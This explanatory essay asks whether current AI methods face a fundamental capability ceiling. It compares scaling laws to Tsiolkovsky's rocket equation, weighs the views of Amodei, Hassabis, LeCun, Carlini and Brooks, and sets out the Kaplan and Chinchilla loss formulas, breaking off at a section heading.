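# Do current AI methods have a ceiling? Fundamental limits and the rocket-equation argument

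## What current AI systems are made of, and what a limit on them could mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants have improved quickly since about 2020, largely because companies have trained bigger models on more data with more computing power. Some researchers expect current methods to match human ability in every kind of mental work. Others think these methods have a ceiling, so that systems may get ever closer to certain abilities, such as solving problems unlike any in their training, without reaching them. Some of these critics compare AI to rocketry, where each further gain in speed multiplies the fuel a rocket needs. The comparison can support the claim that progress takes ever more resources or the claim that it must stop, and judging either one requires some knowledge of how the systems work.

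### How developers build a present-day system

Nearly every leading AI system has a neural network at its core. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, adds them up and passes on a result. The connection strengths are called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs an example through the network and measures the error, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. This procedure is called gradient descent, and deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert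 contributors, gives the example of an image network whose first layers might come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Software turns each token into a list of numbers and feeds the lists to a neural network. The usual network design is the transformer, introduced in 2017, which passes all the tokens in its input through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers for one token using the numbers for other tokens, weighted by relevance. In "the dog chased the ball until it burst", the numbers for "it" can take in more from "ball" than from "dog". After the last layer, the network gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each new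 token gets the same number of layers however hard the question is, and several arguments about limits depend on that fact.

The first and largest phase of training is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The loss measures its prediction error. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Some loss will remain for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. After "her name was", for example, many names could follow, and the preceding words may not settle which. Researchers call this remainder the irreducible loss. Pre-training a frontier model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest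 runs now exceed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Researchers call this number of operations compute. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict the loss from compute, data or model size.

Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text fluently but has had no practice at following instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a check that the answer is right or that the code runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one example of this process. The company first made separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, fine-tuning each on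 high-quality examples and then applying RL. In its RL method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek then trained a single model to match the experts' probabilities on text that the single model had produced, which is a form of distillation.

A trained model can also use more or less compute when it answers. This is called inference compute, and models mainly use more of it by writing a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer and that the model can read back as working memory. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that replied at once said "sugar cube". One that wrote out its reasoning line by line considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans,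 and settled on the coffee bean.

The last layer is ordinary software, known as scaffolding, that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a calculator or a computer's command line. The model writes a command, the software carries it out, and the result comes back as more tokens for the model to read. When this loop runs over many steps toward a user's goal, developers call the whole system an agent. The distinction between the model and the whole system matters for any claim about limits, because testing one doesn't necessarily test the other.

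### Three readings of "the current paradigm"

People who say that the current paradigm has a ceiling mean different things by "current paradigm." On the narrowest reading, it is a text-only transformer trained only to predict the next token. A broader reading also includes what developers now add to that model, namely RL, long chains of thought, and tools. The leading companies sell this combination in 2026, and the phrase "current paradigm" fits it best. The broadest reading covers any deep network trained by gradient descent, regardless of its design or training data.

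The criticism made by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was until recently chief AI scientist at Meta, shows why the difference matters. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying on a podcast, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). His reason was that such models only predict text. Taken literally, his claim is about the narrowest reading of "current methods", and a defender of those methods could accept it and point out that no leading company still relies on next-token prediction alone. In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun extended his criticism to agents, saying that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their own actions.

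LeCun's own proposal still falls within the broadest reading, because it is also deep learning. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes a network that learns from images, sound and other data, compresses them into an abstract summary, and makes predictions about the summary without reconstructing every pixel or word. A robot running one version moved unfamiliar objects on command. So LeCun can be entirely right about language models without deep learning as such having reached a limit.

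Limits do not carry over from the narrow reading to the broader ones. If someone proved that a transformer cannot add two very long numbers in a single pass through its layers, the same network might still manage the sum by writing out the working or using a calculator. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues recount that language models became much more accurate at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Limits mostly do carry over in the other direction. A limit on all deep networks would apply to the network inside an agent, though not to the calculator it calls.

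### Four kinds of limit

The word "limit" is as loose as "paradigm". It covers at least four situations, which differ in what would happen if the available resources grew a hundredfold. This question is practical because the compute behind the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data, according to forecasts cited by Bengio and colleagues.

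A hard ceiling is a level of ability that a method cannot pass however many resources it is given. For example, a bigger flame under an open pan of water at sea level boils the water away faster but does not heat it past about 100°C. A pressure cooker can heat water further, so the limit applies to the open pan and not to cooking in general. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist known for attacks on machine-learning systems, discusses a similar case in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), that of towers and hot-air balloons, which bring people nearer to the moon but can never reach it. If AI faces a hard ceiling, a hundredfold increase in resources would improve it very little when the ceiling is close, but could improve it a great deal when the ceiling is still far off, and the results would then look like ordinary progress.

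When a method's resource requirements rise steeply, it can keep improving, but each equal gain multiplies the resources needed. A loudspeaker needs ten times the power to raise its output by ten decibels, which listeners hear as roughly a doubling of loudness, and ten times as much again for the next ten decibels. If an AI system's ability rises by *b* with every tenfold increase in resources, a hundredfold increase raises it by 2*b*, and a further 2*b* requires ten thousand times the original resources. Rocketry's requirements follow the same general kind of curve. Such a curve puts no level beyond the method's reach, although some levels may be too expensive for anyone to fund.

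A shortage of an input arises when something the method already uses runs out. For AI, this could be text, chips, electricity or money. Progress would resume if every input grew a hundredfold, but any input that did not grow would hold it back. Carlini's example is the American space programme. NASA's share of federal spending started at 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then fell by half. The moon landings ended in 1972, though what rockets could do had not changed. Bengio and colleagues see a similar way AI progress could slow. If the large investments fail to bring in revenue, companies may cut them, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms.

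A missing ingredient is something the method never contained. Bread dough without yeast stays flat no matter how much of it you make. On this view, a hundredfold increase in resources would improve the abilities a system already has but leave one ability near zero until somebody added the missing part, perhaps with few extra resources. A frequent candidate is learning that continues after training. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said that nobody had yet worked out how to change a model over time as it is used. One of the main disputes is whether more resources could supply such an ingredient without anyone designing it.

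These situations can look alike from the outside. Bengio and colleagues compare stalled AI progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Concorde carried passengers at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, so the plateau was not a hard ceiling, though it looks like one on a chart. Concorde stayed rare largely because of expense and noise. A flat line on a chart shows that growth has stopped, but not which kind of limit stopped it or whether a different design would get past it.

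### Stating a threshold so that a test can settle it

Critics who argue for a ceiling usually name a cognitive threshold, an ability they say current methods can approach but never reach. Examples include solving unfamiliar problems and producing new knowledge.

Many proposed thresholds are untestable because no result could show that a system had crossed them. Carlini recalls being fairly sure around 2021 that next-token prediction could not produce text that stayed coherent beyond a few paragraphs. It did, and he gave up the view. He reports that in 2024 others said language models had stopped improving at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. Models trained with RL to reason at length then did better, and people drew a new line further on. If people move the line after every success, it predicts nothing. Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit now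 to a specific line whose crossing would change their mind.

Bengio and colleagues list things that most experts agreed AI could not do, based on evidence published before December 2025. One is carrying out multi-day projects independently. This can be tested once someone specifies the projects, the required success rate and how much human help is allowed. Another is solving mathematics and science problems that need "novel insight". This is harder to test because two examiners could read the same proof and disagree about whether it contained any. The term needs a more precise definition before evidence can support or refute the claim. The test problems must also be new. Developers often train models, knowingly or not, on questions later used to test them, and a high score may then reflect memory.

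A claim about a limit needs to specify the success rate as carefully as the task. A system whose accuracy climbs from 90% to 99% to 99.9% may never reach 100%, but no person does either, so falling short of 100% doesn't show that a system is below human level. Hassabis sets the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity. That standard is clear but severe, since almost every working physicist would also miss it. One clear success at any threshold refutes the claim that a method can never reach it, whereas a failure shows only that one system fell short with the resources it had.

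### The main positions

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a prominent proponent of the view that scaling suffices. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believed what he had written in 2017, that a few things such as compute, broad data and a scalable training objective matter, and clever new methods matter little. He put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He also said that performance on many RL tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time, which means that equal gains require multiplying the training time. Many of his critics accept that this pattern exists but disagree with him about where it leads.

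Hassabis favors scaling plus some new ideas. He thinks AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning, but he is certain that large pre-trained models will be a key component, if not the only one.

LeCun thinks a different architecture is needed. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he sees language models as essentially a dead end and wants systems that can predict how the world will change when they act. Like Amodei, LeCun has a stake in the answer, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build such systems. Transformer notes that other critics of scaling blame how developers train the models rather than the network's design.

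Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote, is among those who think nobody can yet tell how capable language models will become. He would not be surprised if they surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if after five years they had only become cheaper and somewhat better. Bengio and colleagues also find little expert consensus, and say progress could plausibly do anything from stalling before 2030 to accelerating sharply. Carlini suspects that something fundamental will eventually get in the way of exponential growth, but says he has no idea what it will be.

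## The rocket equation and the argument for a ceiling built on it

The comparison between AI and rocketry rests on a formula that the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903. The rocket equation relates the speed a rocket gains to the share of its mass that it burns. The equation alone sets no maximum speed, but the fuel needed rises very fast as the speed increases. Real rockets have a top speed because of the weight of their tanks and engines. AI would therefore have a ceiling for the same reason only if something in AI limited it as that weight limits a rocket.

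### From momentum to a logarithm

A rocket gains speed by throwing gas out behind it. When it expels a little gas at an exhaust speed *v*ₑ, conservation of momentum requires that the rocket's mass times its gain in speed equal the mass of the gas times *v*ₑ. Expelling 1% of the rocket's current mass therefore adds about 1% of *v*ₑ to its speed. The next 1% weighs slightly less, because the rocket is now lighter, but adds the same speed. Equal percentage losses of mass give equal gains in speed, and adding them up produces a logarithm:

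Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the total gain in speed, *m*₀ is the mass at ignition and *m*₁ is the mass after the propellant (the fuel and the oxygen to burn it) is used up. Engineers call *m*₀/*m*₁ the mass ratio. Embry-Riddle's *Rockets & Launch Vehicles*, a university textbook chapter, derives the equation for empty space and then treats gravity and air resistance as extra speed the rocket must supply.

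Suppose the exhaust leaves at 3.5 km/s, roughly what engines burning methane and oxygen achieve. Reaching low Earth orbit takes a Δ*v* of about 9.4 km/s. A satellite 400 km up travels at about 7.7 km/s, and most of the rest is needed to work against gravity during the climb. Solving the equation for the mass ratio gives *m*₀/*m*₁ = e^(9.4/3.5), which is about 14.7. So 93% of the rocket's mass on the launch pad must be propellant, leaving 7% for the tanks, engines and cargo.

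At this exhaust speed, every additional 2.4 km/s doubles the mass ratio. Doubling the Δ*v* to 18.8 km/s would require a ratio of about 215, which is 14.7 squared. The required ratio grows steeply, but the equation gives a finite value for every speed.

### Dead weight and stages

The limit comes from the rocket's structure, which has to grow with the fuel because more propellant needs bigger tanks, stronger frames and larger engines. Embry-Riddle gives typical structural shares of 7–10% of a stage's mass for liquid-fuelled stages that fly once, and 12–18% for reusable boosters. At 8%, a stage carrying no cargo has a mass ratio of 100/8, or 12.5. Its top speed is 3.5 × ln(12.5) = 8.8 km/s, which is not enough to reach orbit.

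As a single stage of this design gets larger, its speed approaches a limit but never passes it. With a one-tonne cargo, a 10-tonne stage reaches 6.3 km/s, a 100-tonne stage 8.5 km/s, a 1,000-tonne stage 8.80 km/s, and a 10,000-tonne stage 8.84 km/s. Some critics expect the same pattern from AI.

Rocket designers get round the limit by dividing the vehicle into stages and dropping each one when it is empty. In a two-stage rocket of 100 tonnes, again with 8% structure and the same exhaust speed, each stage can add 4.7 km/s. The first stage weighs 80.3 tonnes, of which 73.9 are propellant. After burning it, the rocket drops the 6.4 tonnes of empty structure, leaving 19.7 tonnes. The second stage burns 14.5 tonnes of propellant and weighs 1.3 tonnes empty, which leaves 3.9 tonnes of payload in orbit. A single-stage rocket with the same fuel and the same share of structure could not reach the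 combined 9.4 km/s at any size.

On the same assumptions, a third stage would raise the payload to 4.6% of the launch mass, and no number of stages could raise it above 5.4%. Each stage does add 8.8 km/s to the top speed, so staging removes the hard ceiling on speed, but the payload shrinks steeply as the speed rises. Actual launchers are close to these figures. In *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*, the NASA astronaut and chemical engineer Don Pettit gives 85–90% propellant and under 2% useful payload for a rocket bound for orbit, and the two-stage example above is 88% propellant.

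### How the planet sets the threshold

Whether a given top speed is enough depends on where the rocket starts. The speed needed to escape the Moon is about a fifth of that needed to escape Earth, and the single stage that fails on Earth could leave the Moon with more than half its launch mass remaining. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Tyranny (and Power) of Rocket Travel*, Pettit explains that once engineers choose a fuel, Earth's gravity determines how much of the rocket must be propellant.

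Pettit also calculated how large Earth would have to be before nobody could leave it by rocket, as Pomeroy reports in *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here*. Pettit assumed that a rocket could in practice be at most 96% propellant, which means a mass ratio of 25, and that hydrogen and oxygen were the best available fuel. He concluded that rockets could not leave a planet about 50% wider than Earth. The 50% figure is rough. At that mass ratio, hydrogen engines with an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s would reach 14.2 km/s, which is the escape speed of a planet of Earth's density only about 27% wider. More importantly, the calculation uses one mass ratio for the whole vehicle and so leaves out staging.

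The astronomer Hippke (2018) allowed for staging in *Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult* and found a much higher limit. He considered a rocky planet with ten times Earth's mass, similar to Kepler-20 b, where the escape speed is 27.1 km/s against Earth's 11.2. An idealised single-stage rocket with no structural weight would need a mass ratio of about 2,700 there, compared with 26 on Earth. Real multistage rockets need mass ratios of 50 to 150 to escape Earth, and Hippke scaled up from the Falcon Heavy's 83. On that basis, launching one tonne of payload would take 9,000 tonnes of fuel. The James Webb Space Telescope would take 55,000 tonnes, and an Apollo moon mission about 400,000, comparable to the mass of the Pyramid of Cheops.

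Hippke calls that last figure probably a realistic limit given the cost, so his boundary at ten Earth masses is where launches become unaffordable. A firmer limit appears only on worlds with ten times Earth's surface gravity, where each launch would use up a sizable fraction of the planet as fuel. Because the supply of fuel is finite, the inhabitants would in effect face a hard ceiling.

A change of method can also lower the Δ*v* that rockets must supply. *A Tether-Assisted Space Launch System for Super-Earths* (2018) describes a long orbiting cable that would catch a craft and fling it onward, cutting the Δ*v* needed from chemical rockets by 40%. Because the mass ratio grows exponentially with Δ*v*, that cut would reduce Hippke's idealised ratio from 2,700 to a little over 100.

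These estimates of where rockets stop working differ widely, even though they all use the same equation, because they make different assumptions about stages, structure and money. Anyone who applies the comparison to AI has to make similar assumptions with far less evidence.

### Trees, aircraft and rockets as pictures of AI

Comparisons between AI and trips to the moon are much older than large language models. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, likened early successes in AI to climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber gets measurably closer with every branch, but the tree is finite. Hubert Dreyfus called this mistake the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal. The comparison is a sound warning about extrapolation, but it leaves open how anyone could tell, while a particular method is still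 improving, whether it has such a limit.

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (about 2020), the roboticist Rodney Brooks offers a more detailed version based on aviation. He compares the products of AI research from 1956 onward to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that had enough power for its weight to make powered flight possible. Brooks expects this technology to transform economies and daily life, as aircraft did. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, and says that a hundred years of improving the basic architecture of current AI would not achieve it. In his analogy, that would require inventing rockets, which share some technology with aircraft but work on different principles.

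In this analogy, present-day AI is the aircraft and the rocket is a future method that succeeds. An aircraft cannot reach the Moon because its wings need air to generate lift and its engines need oxygen to burn fuel. More fuel would not supply the missing ingredient, so the rocket equation does not explain why the aircraft fails.

Brooks adds that nobody yet knows "how deep is our gravity well." He suggests that if Earth were twice as wide, chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit. Hippke's results suggest otherwise, because a planet twice as wide and equally dense would have eight Earth masses, which is within his limit of ten. The slip does little harm to Brooks's main point, that no one can estimate the difficulty of human-level AI without knowing what technology will produce it. But this uncertainty also weakens his case for comparing current AI to an aircraft, because he cannot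 show that deep learning lacks the principles human-level intelligence requires without knowing what they are. Brooks acknowledges that he began with his beliefs about AI and then looked for an analogy to fit them.

The rocket equation is central to *On Scaling Limits and Open Source*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger ace8. The essay is a clear example of the argument but carries no special authority. According to the essay, going from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about ten thousand times more compute, but ability did not grow ten-thousandfold. Ace8 argues that problems needing long chains of reasoning are different in kind from easy ones and lie beyond a qualitative boundary. In ace8's view, enlarging the same architecture takes more resources each time and "approaches" that boundary without crossing it.

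The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-4 cannot support this conclusion. Ability has no natural unit in which a ten-thousandfold gain would make sense, and on a logarithmic scale ten thousand is four tenfold steps, each of which may have improved ability as much as the last. The rocket equation also has no boundary for a method to approach. In rocketry, only the single stage with its 8% of dead weight behaves the way ace8 describes, and the essay names nothing in a language model that corresponds to it, so the boundary is an assumption.

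ace8 does mention staging, and believes that it has arrived. The candidate is Parcae, a design that runs a question through the same layers repeatedly, with more passes for harder questions. The essay reports that a Parcae model with 770 million parameters (weights) matched a standard model with 1.3 billion. Even if that result holds up, it describes a saving of about 40% in model size. Lighter tanks would be the nearer comparison, because staging lets a rocket reach speeds that no single stage can. And if a change of architecture does get past the boundary, the boundary belonged to one design and tells us little about deep learning as a whole.

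### Altman's logarithm

People who expect scaling to succeed use nearly the same mathematics. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it." By resources he mainly meant training compute, data and inference compute. He added that people could apparently spend arbitrary amounts and keep getting predictable gains.

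The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, focuses on the word "log". He points out that a logarithmic curve has diminishing returns, so each further unit of money or electricity yields less improvement than the one before. Altman stresses that this same curve never flattens completely, while MacKenzie stresses that each equal step in improvement takes several times as much money or electricity as the last. MacKenzie also cites an estimate by two researchers at the institute Epoch AI that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. At fourfold growth, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. On a logarithmic curve, that exponential growth would appear as steady, linear progress.

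Altman expects the spending to continue because he thinks the economic value of intelligence rises faster than exponentially as intelligence rises steadily. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds one step of intelligence. If a step multiplies the system's value by 20, ten times the spending brings in twenty times the return, and the investment gets more attractive as it grows. If a step multiplies value by only 5, the returns fall behind the costs and investors eventually stop. Altman gives no measurement that shows which case holds, and he runs a company that depends on investors believing in the first. His remark about the logarithm is also hard to test, since he gives no measure of intelligence separate from the resources that produce it.

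### A rocket equation for loss

A more exact parallel replaces "intelligence" with loss, which researchers often fit with a scaling law of this form:

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* *C*^(−α)

*C* is the training compute, *A* and α are positive constants fitted to the results, and *L*∞ is the irreducible loss, or floor. Now define a score *V* as −ln(*L* − *L*∞), so that it rises as the loss gets closer to its floor. Substituting the scaling law gives *V* = −ln *A* + α ln *C*. An increase in compute from *C*₀ to *C*₁ therefore raises the score by

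Δ*V* = α ln(*C*₁/*C*₀)

This has the same form as Tsiolkovsky's equation, with the constant α in place of exhaust speed and the growth in compute in place of the mass ratio. The compute required can grow just as steeply as the mass ratio does. With an illustrative α of 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute removes 11% of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes about a million times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of a million.

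However, the formula lets *V* rise forever. Its definition subtracts the floor from *L* before taking the logarithm, so *V* keeps rising as *L* approaches the floor. Higher scores become much harder to reach, but there is no hard ceiling. Without the subtraction, the score would be −ln *L* and would level off at −ln *L*∞, even though the models, the data and the fitted curve would be unchanged. That ceiling would come only from the choice of scale, which can't show whether a method will fall short of human reasoning.

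The floor is also probably not the barrier that critics have in mind. A model that reached *L*∞ would predict each next word as well as the preceding text allows, and no person could do better. Critics could fairly reply that a model could come very close to the floor and still be bad at reasoning. If one token in ten thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and the model's excess loss on each such token is 5, those failures add only 0.0005 to its average loss. That would be a real weakness, but no one could tell from the formula that it existed or that it was permanent.

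### The two missing premises

Setting the terms side by side shows how much of rocketry the AI version leaves out.

| In rocketry | Counterpart in AI | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust speed: gain per unit of ln(mass ratio) | α: gain per unit of ln(compute) | Researchers fit it to training runs |
| Mass ratio | Growth in compute or other resources | Developers can count it |
| Dead weight that grows with the propellant | A burden that grows as fast as the resources and cancels them | Critics have candidates but no agreed measurement |
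| Number of stages | Changes of method that build on an already trained model | People disagree about what counts |
| Escape speed of the planet | Score at which a cognitive threshold lies | Nobody can calculate it |

The logarithm covers only the top two rows. An argument for a hard ceiling also needs a counterpart to dead weight, because without dead weight a single-stage rocket would have no top speed. In AI, this would be something that grows so closely with resources that the ratio inside the logarithm stops increasing. MacKenzie reports a possible small example from Lonneke van der Plas, a specialist in language processing who works on Maltese. Much of the Maltese text online is bad machine translation. A developer who simply gathers more of it gets a much worse model than one who selects carefully, since the junk accumulates along with the useful text. But developers can filter out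 the junk, so it doesn't set a permanent limit.

More serious candidates include the fixed number of layers each token passes through and the errors that accumulate over a long task. Each needs its own evidence. A critic who proposes one should be able to say how the burden grows with resources and what top score it implies, just as a structural share of 8% implies a maximum of 8.8 km/s.

The argument then needs a threshold above that top score. Rocket engineers can calculate theirs before building anything, because a planet's mass and radius determine its escape speed. *Introducing the Exoplanet Escape Factor and the Fishbowl Worlds* (2024) proposes rating planets by dividing that speed by Earth's. Hippke's ten-Earth-mass planet would score 2.4. AI researchers have no such calculation, and nobody can say what loss, or what value of *V*, corresponds to solving unfamiliar problems or producing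 new knowledge. So even a proven maximum would leave the main question open, because it might be higher than the level those abilities require.

Stages complicate both premises. RL applied to a pre-trained model looks something like a second stage, since it starts from the ability that pre-training produced. Whether it raises the maximum or only gets more out of the first stage is an empirical question. Either way, a limit on pre-training alone would not determine what the combined system can do, just as the single-stage limit of 8.8 km/s does not determine what a two-stage rocket can do.

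### Burnt fuel and reusable models

A rocket burns its propellant once, and the next launch needs a full new load. AI has an advantage here, because training consumes electricity and chip time but leaves behind a model that people can run again, copy and build on. Carlini gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. DeepSeek made it by applying RL to its existing model V3, so it did not have to repeat V3's pre-training. An existing model is like a fuel depot in orbit, which lets later missions start with most of the climb already behind them.

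Copying a model increases the amount of work it can do more directly than the difficulty of the tasks it can handle. Altman asks readers to imagine a million copies of a software-engineering agent with the skills of a fairly junior colleague. Together they could do an enormous amount of work, but not necessarily a task that is beyond each of them, just as a million rockets that each reach at most 8.8 km/s could not put any one of them in orbit. The copies could handle harder tasks only if their output went into building a better model.

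Carlini considers that possibility by comparing AI progress to chipmaking instead. Manufacturers could not have jumped straight to today's smallest transistors, because they needed computers built with larger transistors to design the tools. Machine tools improved in the same way, as people used each generation to make a more precise one. Rocket fuel, by contrast, can't be used to make better rocket fuel. Language models can already write code and produce training data for their successors, so chipmaking may be the closer parallel. Carlini still thought in 2025 that very fast progress from models improving their own successors was somewhat unlikely.

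Rockets and AI also differ in how much their efficiency has improved. The chemistry of fuels confines exhaust speed to a narrow range. Hydrogen and oxygen, the best pair in common use, reach about 4.6 km/s at most. In AI, Altman claims that the cost of using a given level of ability falls about tenfold every year, and he cites a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Rocket fuel has had no comparable improvement, though prices are an imperfect guide to AI's efficiency because they also reflect competition and cheaper hardware, and the price of running a model is different from the cost of training a better one.

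Improvements in exhaust speed, when they come, help far more because exhaust speed is outside the logarithm. Doubling it, which is roughly what nuclear-heated hydrogen offers over chemical engines, would cut the mass ratio for reaching orbit from 14.7 to 3.8. A new training method that makes each unit of compute as effective as ten acts inside the logarithm, so it adds the same gain as using ten times the compute. Many such improvements in succession can carry a method a long way up the curve, but they don't make the curve less steep. Only a method that raised α would change how much improvement a given multiple of compute brings. If a hard ceiling exists, improvements inside the logarithm bring a method to it sooner without raising it.

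### Whether anyone has to prove a limit

Carlini objects to all the moon comparisons. Physics can explain exactly why towers and balloons fail to reach the moon, but he knows of no comparable law for language models, and he regards the limits critics propose as assumptions. MacKenzie notes that the scaling laws optimists rely on have a similar weakness, because they are empirical generalisations and could break down.

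Carlini's objection shows that we can't infer a ceiling for language models from the ceilings of other methods, but it doesn't show that language models have no ceiling. Balloons were unable to reach the moon long before anyone could explain why, and Brooks remarks that two centuries ago nobody could have argued convincingly either way about chemical rockets. We may lack a law that limits language models because there is no limit, or because nobody has discovered the law yet. Mathematicians have proved some limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. Those results are as firm as any law of physics, but they concern much narrower abilities than human-level ability.

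Carlini then applies the objection to his own side. Anyone who claims that a machine can do everything a person can, only better, has to support that claim rather than demand proof that it is impossible. Every technology people have tried to scale has met obstacles. No one could have packed a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, and computing kept advancing only because the transistor replaced them. He therefore suspects that language models will meet an obstacle too.

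He then suggests that the burden of explanation may shift to the doubter once researchers have shown a trend across six orders of magnitude and predict that it will hold for three more. This is reasonable if the prediction concerns the same quantity as the trend. A loss curve supports predictions about loss, but someone who uses it to predict that models will reason as well as people is also making a claim about how loss relates to reasoning, and needs evidence for that claim. A critic who says models will never reason that well is making an equally definite claim, and needs to identify a mechanism that would prevent it.

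## Pre-training: what each tenfold increase in compute buys

Pre-training provides the best record of how extra resources improve AI, because researchers can train many models that differ only in size and data and compare their losses. The field has relied most on formulas from two research teams. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute under the first formula and about ninety times under the second. Most of this difference arises because the formulas define the loss to be halved differently.

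### A formula without a floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The network's shape, such as whether it had a few wide layers or many narrow ones, made little difference. When the team divided compute well between model size and data, the loss followed a simple curve:

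*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050

*C* is the training compute, and *C*₀ is a constant that positions the curve. The value of *C*₀ depends on how the software splits text into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning. The exponent is 0.05, as in the earlier rocket-equation example, so ten times the compute again cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss again takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰). Here those figures apply to the whole loss because the formula has no floor.

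Taken literally, this formula lets the loss fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend had to level off because language is partly unpredictable, and their own results gave a second reason. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model, so the training data grew only as *C*^0.26. At that rate, their separate formula for data allowed the loss to fall only as about *C*^(−0.03), more slowly than the compute formula predicted. The two formulas therefore contradict each other once compute is large enough.

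The contradiction appeared at about 9 × 10²³ operations, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. The team expected its scaling laws to break down by then and conjectured that transformers might have extracted all the reliable information in text and reached their best possible performance. It warned that the numbers could be ten times too high or too low. The largest training runs now use over a hundred times that compute, and models have kept improving, partly through better data and RL. The team's training recipe turned out to increase data too slowly as compute grew.

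### A formula with a floor, and its correction

The new recipe came from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted their final losses with this formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however large *N* and *D* become. The second term is the extra loss from using a model too small to represent the best predictor, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited data. *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The published values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

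For a tenfold increase in compute, the 2020 recipe called for a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and tokens by about 3.2 times each. The recommendations differed partly because of the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, which developers normally reduce as training proceeds. The earlier team reduced it on the same schedule in every run, whatever the run's length, and so underestimated what shorter runs could achieve.

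Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

Chinchilla's recipe was sound, but its published formula used inaccurate constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts. The published formula fitted these points badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had used 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of DeepMind's lead researchers later confirmed, and DeepMind's paper had rounded β from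 0.2849 to 0.28. The re-fit gives *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and its best ratio is again about 20 tokens per parameter.

### A million times or fifty times

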